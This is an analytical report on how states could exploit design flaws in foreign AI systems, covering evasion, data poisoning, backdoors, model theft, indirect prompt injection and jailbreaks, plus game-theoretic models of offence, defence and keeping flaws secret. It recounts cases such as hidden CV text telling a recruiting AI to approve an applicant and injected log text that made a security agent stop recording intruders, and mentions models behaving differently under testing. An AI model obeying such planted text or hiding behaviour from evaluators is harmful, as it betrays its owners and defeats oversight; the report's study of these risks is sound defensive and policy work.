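# Exploiting Design Flaws in Foreign AI Systems: State Operations and the Balance of Attack and Defence

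## What a design flaw in an AI system is and what a state could do with one

An AI system is a computer system built around a model, which is a large set of numbers that an automatic training process has adjusted until the system performs some task well, such as spotting vehicles in aerial photographs, flagging suspicious network traffic or answering questions. The model's rules come from the examples in its training data rather than from a programmer, and some of them fail on inputs that an opponent has chosen carefully. Such a weakness is a design flaw, meaning that it comes from how the system learns or how its makers put it together. A patch can remove a software flaw, which is an error in ordinary program code, but correcting a single line of code cannot remove a design flaw. States that use AI in their armed forces, intelligence services and infrastructure also take on its design flaws,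 and rival states can look for them. Military or intelligence action against an opponent's AI systems is called counter-AI.

Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024.

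Exploiting a design flaw in an AI system is different from using AI to find flaws in ordinary software, such as a browser or an operating system. Governments keep some flaws in ordinary software secret, above all zero-days, which the maker does not yet know about and for which no patch exists. Such a secret loses much of its value once another party finds the same flaw independently (rediscovery). Vassilev and colleagues note that both attackers and defenders could search with AI, and more searching should shorten the time that flaws stay secret. Secrecy works differently for design flaws in AI systems, because the general weakness is public knowledge and only the particular attack is secret.

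### The layers of an AI system

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), by Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides AI systems into models, data, software, run-time environment and hardware. If we count the run-time environment as software and add the people who operate the system, there are five layers, each of which can fail in its own way.

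In most cases, no single organisation controls all of a large model's training data. Many public datasets are lists of links to files on other people's servers, and whoever controls one of those servers can alter what the next model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of such a dataset.

A trained model is hard to inspect. A company that adopts open-source software can often read the code for signs of tampering, but it may have no comparable way to check the numbers that make up a model.

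The software around a model has the same kinds of weaknesses as other software. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022 that did not depend on machine learning. Attackers uploaded a malicious package under the name of a genuine component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, and the package sent private data out from the machines that installed it. Hardware can also leak data, because a hostile program on the same machine as a model can exploit electrical disturbances between memory cells to infer secrets stored there.

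Operators can trust a system too much or too little, and an attacker can exploit either error. Some research suggests that programmers who rely heavily on AI coding assistants write less secure code, so an attacker who can subtly steer the assistant could use it to introduce vulnerabilities. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an early policy study, describes an attacker who makes a security camera raise the alarm at stray cats until the guards lose trust in it and switch it off.

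Smith and Ingram think that an attacker who is already inside the network will often find conventional attacks on the AI component more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. That seems right, and it means that a design flaw is most useful when a state cannot break into the network but can still supply some of the system's input, such as a vehicle under a drone's camera or a web page that a foreign AI will read.

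### The kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that an AI system misjudges it. Researchers have made an image classifier misread road signs by putting stickers on them, and have printed spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. The Belfer Center compares this with the inflatable tanks that the Allies set out in 1944 to convince German reconnaissance that the invasion would come at the Pas de Calais. Those tanks had to look real to a human eye, whereas a few odd marks may be enough to fool a machine. Evasion outside the laboratory is often crude. Among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 evasion attempts, made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring the picture.

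Data poisoning means putting material into training data so that the trained system misbehaves. In the Belfer Center's example, a military trains a system to detect enemy aircraft, and the enemy corrupts the data so that the system misses certain types. Vassilev and colleagues describe a slower version against industrial plants. Operators often retrain intrusion-detection software on data from the running plant, so an attacker who feeds it false sensor signals during retraining can make it classify a later attack as normal.

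A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained system that appears only under a chosen condition. In one experiment, a model read stop signs correctly but mistook one for a speed limit sign when it had a small coloured square on it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or tampering with the model directly. The attacker usually needs some influence over how the system is made and some control over its later inputs, but can then choose when to trigger the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a backdoor can survive later safety training.

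A model is a file, so an intruder can steal it by copying it. An attacker without access to the file can send the model many questions and reconstruct parts of it from the answers. Researchers have used this method to recover the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models, which is far from a whole model. Related attacks try to recover the training data. In one early experiment, researchers reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model.

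Hijacking an AI agent is the newest of these attacks and probably the one that matters most for office and intelligence work. An agent is an AI system that acts as well as answers, for example by opening files, sending messages or running programs. If an attacker can place text where the agent will read it, the agent may follow that text as an instruction. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's AI, which scores applications, to approve him.

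Criminals have gone beyond hiding text in CVs. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Clubic, 2026) includes a case closer to a spy's interests. In it, a manager at the security company Check Point describes a firm whose AI agents read its security logs for signs of intrusion. Hackers planted text in the logged traffic that made the agent stop recording them, then used a second message to return it to normal. The account is second-hand, names no victim and comes from a company that sells protection, so it is better evidence that such attacks are plausible than that they are common.

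A jailbreak is an attack by the system's user, who words a request so that it gets past the model's restrictions. An availability attack makes the system useless or slow, for instance through inputs that need far more computing than normal ones.

### Why a patch does not settle the matter

A design flaw in an AI system is statistical. The model has learned patterns that hold for the examples it saw but fail on some others, and nobody can list those others in advance, whereas an ordinary software flaw is a wrong line of code that someone can correct. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the record of an expert workshop, adds that people often cannot agree on what counts as a flaw. Sunglasses, for example, defeat face recognition, but most people who wear them are not trying to attack the system.

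David C compares the hijacking of agents to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers stopped this attack by separating commands from data, so that the database cannot run what a visitor types. A language model has no such separation. It receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's document as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to give the owner's words more weight, or mark the stranger's words as untrusted, but these measures make a hijacking less likely, not impossible. He thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix this the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

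Many models may also share the same flaw. An attacker can build a substitute model, work out an attack on it at leisure, and then use the attack on the real target. When an attack made for one system works on another, this is called transfer. It seems to happen because models trained for the same task end up drawing similar boundaries between categories. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can therefore serve as practice targets for attacks on closed systems. Agents can share flaws too. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported in July that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days, all through one shared flaw. But attacks don't always transfer. Musser and colleagues point out that some organisations update their models constantly and others adapt them locally, so an attack that works on one version may fail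 on another. Laboratory success rates, discussed later, bear on how much a state could rely on transfer.

Existing fixes are partial. Developers can retrain a model on examples of attacks paired with the correct answers, but this is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. They can average its answers over many slightly blurred copies of an input, which gives a mathematical guarantee, but only for some inputs and only against small changes. They can also try to prove a model safe with formal logic, but so far this does not scale well to large models. Other defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that got past 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another that broke 13 published defences. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will bring it out.

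Defenders can still block particular attacks. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a way to extract data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A director of the French security firm Sekoia told Clubic that defences have since adapted, but that he considers the principle still valid. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (2026) describes a hijacking that a security firm says it caught on a customer's machine and then reproduced on two leading coding agents. Both agents had worked as designed, so their makers had nothing to patch. Owners can limit the damage, above all by denying an agent powerful tools while it reads text from strangers. A state that collects design flaws should therefore expect this type of flaw to last for years, but any single attack to stop working without notice.

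### What a state could want, and the access it needs

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by three main goals: breaking a system's privacy, integrity or availability. The first three aims in the table below closely follow that division. Sabotage can involve more than one of these goals, and bargaining power has no technical counterpart.

| Aim | What the state gains | Attacks that serve it | Access it needs |
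|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The model, its training data, or files that an agent can open | Model theft, data extraction, agent hijacking | Permission to send queries, an intrusion, or text placed where the agent reads |
| Deception | A false picture in the rival's system | Evasion, backdoors, agent hijacking | Control over what the system sees; for a backdoor, also a hand in its making |
| Denial | A system that is slow, useless or switched off | Availability attacks, broad data poisoning, false alarms | Queries, training data, or control of the scene |
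| Sabotage | Lasting damage to the model or to what it controls | Data poisoning, tampering with the model, agent hijacking | Training data, the model file, its source code, or text that reaches an agent with powerful tools |
| Bargaining power | Concessions from a rival that fears any of these | Any of them, held in reserve | Access that lasts, and a way to make the threat believable |

A state has more trouble than a researcher getting access to the system it wants to attack. Recent attacks on image classifiers in public services typically need fewer than 1,000 queries and no inside knowledge, but outsiders cannot query a foreign targeting system. The Belfer Center suggests stealing the model, stealing the training data to build a copy, or, failing that, gathering similar data to build a rougher copy. The first two options require ordinary espionage and hacking. Agents may be the exception,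 because they are designed to read what outsiders write and need access to their owner's files to do their work.

A state could also use a design flaw as bargaining power. A state that reveals a zero-day to threaten someone tends to lose it, because the victim patches the vulnerability. A design flaw should be more likely to remain usable after a demonstration, although the victim can still retrain the model, restrict what it can do or stop relying on it.

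### The early policy debate

American policy researchers had made much of this argument before anyone worried about agents. The Belfer Center made the case for offence in 2019, arguing that attacks on AI would turn a rival's investment into a weakness, much as jamming did with radar, and that practising them would teach the United States how to harden its own systems. In May 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a research agenda by Ben Buchanan that, by CSET's summary, called for a thorough study of the steps hackers would take against machine learning. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, named errors, leaked secrets and loss of service as three effects of an attack. CSET later carried a forecast that the US military and its adversaries might soon be in an "interminable battle" over each other's AI. These works reason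 mostly from laboratory results on image recognition, and are best read as arguments about what states might do.

One of two recurring questions is the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. The Belfer Center argued that attackers have the advantage because the data used to build a model is finite, while the variations an attacker can invent are infinite. This is good evidence that some successful attack exists, but not that a state can find it in time, use it on real cameras in real weather, and know that it worked. Vassilev and colleagues accept that no defence is complete, but still expect testing before release to make many attacks too laborious or difficult for would-be attackers. The balance may also differ by type of attack, with hijacking taking far fewer resources to attempt than placing a backdoor in a guarded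 military model.

The other question is the equities decision, a government's choice between keeping a flaw for its own use and disclosing it so that it can be fixed. The United States has a formal process for software flaws. The Belfer Center argued that AI reverses the usual dilemma, because "the vulnerability is known but the remedy is unknown". If nobody can patch the flaw and the adversary can already exploit it, a government loses nothing by staying silent and is free to use the flaw offensively. The study made an exception for attacks so sophisticated that the adversary could not have devised them alone, because those might leak and be used against the country that made them. That exception may cover more attacks than it appears to. It is well known that image classifiers are brittle, but very few people know which pattern defeats one particular country's drones, and that knowledge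 can leak or transfer like any other weapon. How much harm this does at home depends on exposure, the share of a country's own systems that have the flaw it could exploit abroad. The Belfer Center also noted that a government might want to keep a defence secret, because publishing it would protect the adversary's systems as well as domestic companies.

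## Models of attack, defence and the choice to keep a flaw secret

Scholars of international relations have argued about the offence-defence balance for decades, and later writers applied the idea to hacking and built models of the choice to keep a software flaw secret. This work is mostly about attacks on computer networks. It is still a good place to start, because formal models require explicit assumptions, which lets readers identify those that are reasonable for software but fail for design flaws in AI systems.

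### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states arm against each other even when all of them would be content with things as they are. No higher authority can enforce their promises, and many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma, and it can arise without an aggressor. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut other states off from their trade and colonies.

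Jervis explains the logic with a game called the Stag Hunt. Hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet a hunter who doubts the others will chase a rabbit himself. His doubts matter less if he is well fed. Similarly, a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while a fragile state has to react to the first ambiguous sign. An army that can still fight with its AI switched off should therefore find restraint easier than one that cannot.

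Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covers the cases in which only Britain builds, only Russia builds and both build, and it recommends building. It omits the case in which neither builds. An official who assumes that a rival is already searching for flaws in his country's AI can easily overlook the equivalent case, in which neither country searches for flaws in the other's AI.

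The security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage, because a state can then make itself much safer while making others only slightly less safe. It is also milder when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a state can then arm without frightening anyone. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* combines these two variables into four possible worlds, and by this logic the worst is the one where attack is easier and nobody can tell attackers from defenders. Counter-AI seems to meet at least the second of these conditions, because a team that studies how to fool a foreign image classifier does much the same work as a team that tests its own country's classifiers, often on the same open-weight models.

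Jervis separates two meanings of "advantage". The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar to offset each dollar that its rival spends on attack. If it can spend less, an arms race tends to die down, because each reaction is smaller than the increase that provoked it. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces that both sides already have. This matters most in a crisis, and it bears on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage bids for dominant AI. A design flaw could favour offence in one sense but not the other. Cheap attacks would favour it in the first sense, while an attack that stops working when the victim retrains its model would give the holder a reason to strike early, even if it had been expensive to develop.

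Governments act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and those beliefs have often been wrong. In 1914 most governments expected a quick war that would reward whoever moved first, but trenches and machine guns produced a deadlock. Britain and France concluded that defence would keep its advantage, while Germany looked for tactics that would break a stalemate. Between the wars, armies could watch each other's manoeuvres, but a state estimating a rival's secret collection of attacks on AI systems has far less evidence.

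### The balance between two particular opponents

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that there is no general answer to whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though many officials and analysts believe they do. She compares what each side gains from an operation, minus its costs, for one pair of opponents and one goal at a time. In an exchange published by the scholarly forum ISSF, she called the balance "a dyadic, not systemic, variable".

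The costs of attack and defence depend largely on skill. A large computer system contains many flaws, and defenders are unlikely to find them all first, but a well-run organisation can check its software before release, scan for weaknesses and install updates promptly. In her policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton attributes most defensive failures to poor management and most offensive successes to simple goals. Copying files, for example, is a simpler goal than making a machine break in a particular way without anyone noticing.

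Her test case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, and by her estimate it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Most of the money went on intelligence, because the attackers had to know how the plant's engineers ran their centrifuges. Engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down, and hacking can't retrieve what was never recorded. The high cost did not make the attack irrational, because both sides valued the nuclear programme at far more than they spent fighting over it.

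One case cannot establish a general theory. Valeriano, in a review for ISSF, called Stuxnet a likely outlier and objected that Slayton's article does not justify choosing it. Costs are also very hard to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by six orders of magnitude. Slayton's narrower point holds despite both problems, because it requires only that some goals take much more knowledge to achieve than others.

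This point applies well to AI systems. Getting an office AI agent to send out a file is a simple goal, and the attacker may need little more than a way to feed the agent text. Making a rival's targeting system miss certain vehicles on a certain day is closer to Stuxnet. The attacker would have to know which model the rival uses, when it was last retrained, which other sensors feed into the decision and whether an officer checks the result, and much of this is known to people but not written down.

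Slayton also concludes that because attackers and defenders need nearly the same skills, a state can maintain those skills by attacking its own systems under controlled conditions. It need not practise on adversaries or hoard vulnerabilities, and hoarding leaves its own infrastructure open to attack. For AI, this seems right about general skill, but testing its own models won't show a state how a particular foreign system works.

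### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that results can change when attackers and defenders both double their efforts. A wall along half a border has much less than half the value of a complete one, because the attacker can walk round it. A defender who can afford the complete wall gets more value from each metre, even if the attacker's budget has grown at the same rate.

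One model describes a conflict with a function F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. One measure of the balance between attack and defence is how that success changes as both investments grow in a fixed ratio. Another is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves a chosen result, where a higher number means an easier attack.

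Their model of zero-days works as follows. A system contains N flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. A flaw that only the attacker finds becomes a zero-day, and the defender patches every flaw that it finds itself. The expected number of zero-days is then

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and five units of effort on each side, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has patched half of them, which leaves 2.5 zero-days. As both sides invest more, this number rises and then falls, as the middle column of the table shows, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. The second measure shows the same pattern. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs only two units of effort against a defender who spends five, but ten against a defender who spends nine.

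| Effort by each side | Usable flaws if every fix works (Garfinkel and Dafoe) | Usable flaws if half the fixes work (this report's adaptation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 4.55 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

The last column changes one assumption. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a defender who finds a flaw removes it, which is reasonable for software flaws, but a defender often cannot remove a design flaw. If each fix works with probability f, the number of usable flaws becomes A × (1 − f × D/N), as long as neither side has found everything. When f is one half or less, this number never falls as both sides increase their investment equally. More research therefore helps the attacker until both sides know every flaw, including some that the defender knows about but cannot fix.

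Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that are together enough to produce the rise and fall. First, fully defending a point must make attacks there nearly useless. Second, the defender must have the resources to fully defend every point. Third, the attacker must be able to find gaps when spending is lower. Fourth, success at a single gap must be worth having. The last two conditions seem to hold for most AI systems, but the first two are doubtful because defences are partial and nobody can list all the inputs that would fool a model.

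Missile defence also fails the second condition, and it may be the better comparison. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender sends the same number of interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor sometimes misses. If the attacker fires ten times as many missiles and the defender fires ten times as many interceptors, ten times as many missiles get through. A filter that stops 99% of attempts to hijack an agent has the same weakness, because it lets through one attempt in a hundred, or ten in a thousand.

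A defender can close off a route without finding every attack that uses it. Denying an agent powerful tools, for example, blocks many attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it also makes the agent less useful. Whether defence can saturate an AI system therefore depends partly on how much usefulness its owner will give up, and a military can probably give up more than a company that sells assistants.

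The result also depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. In an older debate about software, Rescorla argued that attackers seldom find the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searching achieves little. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this is true when effort is low but not when it is high. They add that automated tools might lead both sides to more of the same flaws, which would help defenders. Shared models and attacks that transfer between models could produce a similar overlap in AI, but this would help only defenders who can act on what they find.

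Defenders will also not all invest at the same rate. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the idea to trailing-edge organisations, those slow to take up new defences. If such a defender stays at one unit of effort while attackers go from one unit to eight, the original formula gives 7.2 zero-days instead of 0.9. A country's average spending can therefore mask high exposure in hospitals, town councils and small suppliers.

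### How AI shifts the cyber balance, and what carries over

Lohn, whose 2020 primer was an early work on attacks against AI, has since asked how AI will change cyber conflict in general. He collected nine arguments from the literature that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, along with 48 propositions about cyber conflict by Healey, Nandrajog and Robert Jervis. He concluded that AI will strengthen some of these, weaken others and leave some unchanged, so there is no single answer to which side it favours. He calls his assessments preliminary.

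In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) is more worried about attackers. He grants that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them watch more systems and respond faster, but three developments could reverse this. First, the best models need more and more computing power to run, so a defender may be unable to afford them for its whole network, while an attacker can concentrate them on one target. Second, AI systems may carry out complete attacks without human help, which could remove the months of planning that sophisticated operations have taken. Withers thinks this delay partly explains why cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Third, AI remains unreliable, and attackers who don't mind collateral damage can tolerate failures more easily than defenders can.

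Others expect the advantage to shift over time. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that attackers will have opportunities in the short term but defenders will have the advantage in the long term. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same order for software. State-associated groups are already using AI tools in cyber operations, according to security analyses by AI companies cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

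Lohn and Withers write mainly about AI as a tool of attack and defence. The table lists some of their factors and whether each also applies when the AI system is the target. The entries in the right-hand column are inferences from the properties of design flaws, not findings by either author.

| Factor | Raised by | Does it carry over to attacks on AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need only one success | Lohn | Yes for an agent that holds secrets; less for a camera that sees the same vehicle many times |
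| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Lohn | Yes for a closed military system; weakly for an agent that reads the open web |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Lohn | Partly, because a manipulated input may look like any other |
| Attack takes time | Lohn | Yes if the attacker must first steal or imitate the model; hardly at all for hidden text |
| Defence requires reliability | Lohn | Strongly, because training against attacks usually costs accuracy on normal inputs |
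| The best AI is expensive to run | Withers | Strongly, because a defender must test many kinds of input and an attacker needs one that works |
| AI could automate a whole attack | Withers | Yes for stealing a model or its data; no for placing an object in front of a sensor |
| AI is unreliable | Withers | Strongly, because the unreliability is itself what the attacker exploits |

The last row needs a qualification. A criminal who sends out a million hijacking attempts can accept a high failure rate, but a commander cannot accept one when sending aircraft past an air-defence system whose AI should be blind to them. Unreliability favours attackers who can try many times and lose little when they fail, and is much less useful to a state that gets one attempt and must know beforehand that it will work.

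Defenders also have difficulty finding out how exposed they are. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. That finding concerns what AI models can do rather than how an enemy can fool them. But if it extends to hidden behaviour such as backdoors, defenders will learn less from their spending on tests than they do in the models of attack and defence above.

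### Why states stockpile

A government that finds a flaw may leave it unfixed to use against others, a choice the models so far leave out. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia modelled this choice as two games in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (2010). In each, a state that discovers a vulnerability must either share what it knows to protect itself or seek an offensive advantage while remaining at risk. One game describes a cold war in which states only stockpile vulnerabilities, and the other allows them to attack. Their companion paper, *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, reports that in both games at least one state has an incentive to be aggressive instead of securing its own systems.

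A published patch protects everyone who uses the product, including the rival, which offsets part of the benefit of disclosing the flaw. The state with fewer vulnerable systems at home gains least from the patch, so it has the strongest reason to stay silent. The prediction that at least one state will stay silent depends on assumed payoffs, and it does not imply that both will. But if nobody else has found the flaw, one silent state is enough to leave everyone's systems unpatched.

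Disclosing a flaw also has a military use. A complete fix disables any exploit for the same flaw that a rival may secretly hold, and a partial fix makes that exploit less effective.

### A worked example of keeping or disclosing a flaw

The following example is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. A government knows of a flaw in an AI system that its rival uses and that some organisations at home use too. Let

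- b be the yearly benefit of keeping the flaw,
- r the yearly chance that a rival finds it and uses it,
- L the loss if every system at home were hit,
- e exposure, the share of systems at home that have the flaw, and
- f the share of that exposure that a fix removes.

Assume that disclosure ends the benefit. Keeping the flaw is then worth b − r·e·L a year, the benefit less the expected loss.

If the government tells only the maker, it loses the benefit b, and the fix shrinks the exposed part to (1 − f)·e. A rival may still find the flaw, so the expected loss is r·(1 − f)·e·L. Private disclosure is therefore better than keeping the flaw secret when r·f·e·L exceeds b.

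If the government discloses the flaw publicly, the same fix becomes available, but attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. In the example, they attack every system that remains unfixed, so the loss is (1 − f)·e·L. Public disclosure is therefore better than keeping the flaw secret only when (r + f − 1)·e·L exceeds b.

With b = 10, the table gives the value that e·L, the possible loss at home, must exceed before disclosure is the better choice.

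| Fix and kind of disclosure | Rival seldom finds the flaw (r = 0.06) | Rival often finds it (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete fix (f = 1), private or public | 167 | 20 |
| Half fix (f = 0.5), private | 333 | 40 |
| Half fix (f = 0.5), public | Never | Never |

The best choice depends heavily on the chance of rediscovery, which is why the measured rates for software, covered in the next section, have been so important in this debate. It also depends on the quality of the fix. Halving f doubles the loss that a government must face at home before private disclosure becomes the better choice. Publication is much more sensitive to f, and can be the better choice only if f is greater than 1 − r. When r is 0.06, a fix would have to remove more than 94% of the exposure, and few defences against attacks on AI come near that.

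So the example gives governments a reason to keep design flaws secret more often than software flaws, and to tell makers quietly when they do disclose. The case for quiet disclosure depends on a maker who can deliver the fix. Nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model, and its users may protect themselves only if they hear about the problem. Suppose a private warning removes half the exposure but a public one removes 90%, because users restrict what their systems can do. With r = 0.5, the threshold for public disclosure falls to 25, below the 40 for private disclosure, but with r = 0.06 publication is still never the best choice.

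The example also applies to the Belfer Center's argument for offence, that everyone knows the weakness and nobody knows the remedy. These two facts favour opposite choices. If rivals can already exploit the weakness, r is close to 1, which favours addressing it at home. Only the lack of a remedy, which puts f close to zero, favours silence. With a partial remedy (f = 0.5) and r = 1, disclosure is the better choice once e·L exceeds 20, provided that the owners of the exposed systems have not already acted.

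When e is near zero, keeping the flaw secret wins unless L is very large. In this example, a state that finds a weakness in a foreign air-defence model, built by a foreign firm from foreign data, has no reason to tell anyone. But officials can easily underestimate e, because transfer means that the flaw may also exist in systems with a different name and maker. If L is 1,000 and officials estimate e at 1%, the possible loss is 10, which is below every threshold in the table. If the attack also works on other models and the true figure is 10%, the loss is 100, and disclosure becomes the better choice in two of the six cases across r = 0.06 and r = 0.5, or in three if the complete fix counts as both private and public. How far countries actually share models has to be measured.

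 The cases that change are the ones in which rivals often find the flaw.

A government can also protect its own agencies quietly and tell nobody else. With a possible loss of 100, a half fix and r = 0.5, private disclosure is better than silence. But if government systems account for 70 of the 100 and the government can protect them this way, the remaining loss of 30 falls below the threshold of 40. By this arithmetic, keeping the flaw secret is then the better choice, and private companies and their customers carry the risk.

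### When to use a perishable attack

A government that keeps an attack must also decide when to use it. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev published a model of this timing problem in 2014. A simpler calculation, again only an illustration, can show how design flaws might differ from zero-days. Let V be the value of still having the attack next year, p the chance that it survives the year unused, and q the chance that it survives being used. Using it now is worthwhile when the immediate gain exceeds (p − q)·V.

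Let V be 100. A well-hidden zero-day might have p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, since the victim will probably patch it after an attack. The government should then wait for an occasion worth more than 70. A weakness that the victim cannot patch might have p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, which lowers the threshold to 20. An attack tuned to one version of a model might have p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, because routine retraining may ruin it, and the threshold is 30. In these examples lasting weaknesses encourage early use because they will probably survive it, and fragile attacks do so because they may soon stop working anyway. This is unwelcome in a crisis, when Jervis's second test, whether a state loses by waiting, applies.

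Using an attack can also change whether a government should disclose the flaw. An attack leaves evidence, which the victim may study and use to attack the sender. If this raises r from 0.06 to 0.5, the threshold for private disclosure with a half fix drops from 333 to 40. A government with 100 to lose at home should therefore keep the flaw secret until it uses the attack, then disclose it privately. It would do well to have the domestic fix ready before the first use.

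### What the models leave out

All of these models depend on numbers that have to be estimated separately. Nobody outside government can observe b, and inside government the agency that wants to keep a flaw secret may well be the one that estimates its benefit. Expected values also hide how bad the worst case is. In the example, a 6% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 60, but no government would regard them as equal if losing 1,000 meant losing a war.

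Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has one round, and they decline to draw firm conclusions about peace and war from it. The worked example treats r as fixed, although a rival that suspects a stockpile has a reason to search harder. It also leaves out allies and neutral countries, which may run the same AI systems and be harmed by the secrecy, though they had no say in it.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI to strengthen its cyber resilience, among other things. In the worked example, resilience lowers L and so strengthens the case for keeping flaws secret. In Jervis's argument, resilience lets a state relax because it can survive being cheated. But Jervis adds that a state which becomes safe by growing more powerful than others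 can exploit them, and that they will arm in response. A country that hardened its own AI while stockpiling attacks on everyone else's would look very much like that state to its rivals.

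## What happened when governments kept software flaws secret

Ordinary hacking is the nearest precedent that can supply numbers for the models. Intelligence agencies have long kept zero-days for their own use, along with exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a computer. The public had almost no data on this practice until 2017, when two research teams measured how often other people find the same flaws. In May of that year, criminals used a leaked American exploit to attack computers around the world.

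### How long a secret lasts

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined a private collection of 207 working zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders almost never see such collections. This one came from a group that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY to protect its anonymity. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for what a capable state might hold. For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone had since made the flaw public.

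The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature, including the type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was open, clearly predicted how long an exploit lasted, but the sample may have been too small to reveal one that did.

The rediscovery rate, the share of a stockpile that outsiders have found and disclosed, depends on how often the holder clears out dead exploits. The median was 5.76% with a yearly clear-out and 0.87% with one every 90 days, while the rate over the whole 14 years was 40%. Ablon and Bogart warn that people who quote a rate without its period can make the same data support either side of the debate. At a steady 5.76% a year, a flaw has about a one in four chance of being found and disclosed within five years.

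In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied flaws that people had reported to software makers. They collected more than 2,600 records, nearly all of serious flaws, from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, an encryption library used by many websites. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two independent parties had reported it, which was true of 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but OpenSSL had only two cases among 57 flaws.

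These figures come from a revised version. The original relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database, but *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) soon acknowledged that Google's own testing software had generated many of the duplicates and that others were repeat reports from one person. Manual checking lowered the rates for both browsers. The revision also dropped Herr and colleagues' earlier claim that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

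| | Private collection | Public bug reports |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 207 exploits, about 127 with accurate dates | More than 2,600 flaws |
| First finder | A group whose products governments use | Anyone who reports the flaw to its maker |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone else makes the flaw public | A second party reports it, usually before a patch is out |
| Rate | 5.76% in a year | 12.7% overall |
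| Open to checking | No | Largely |

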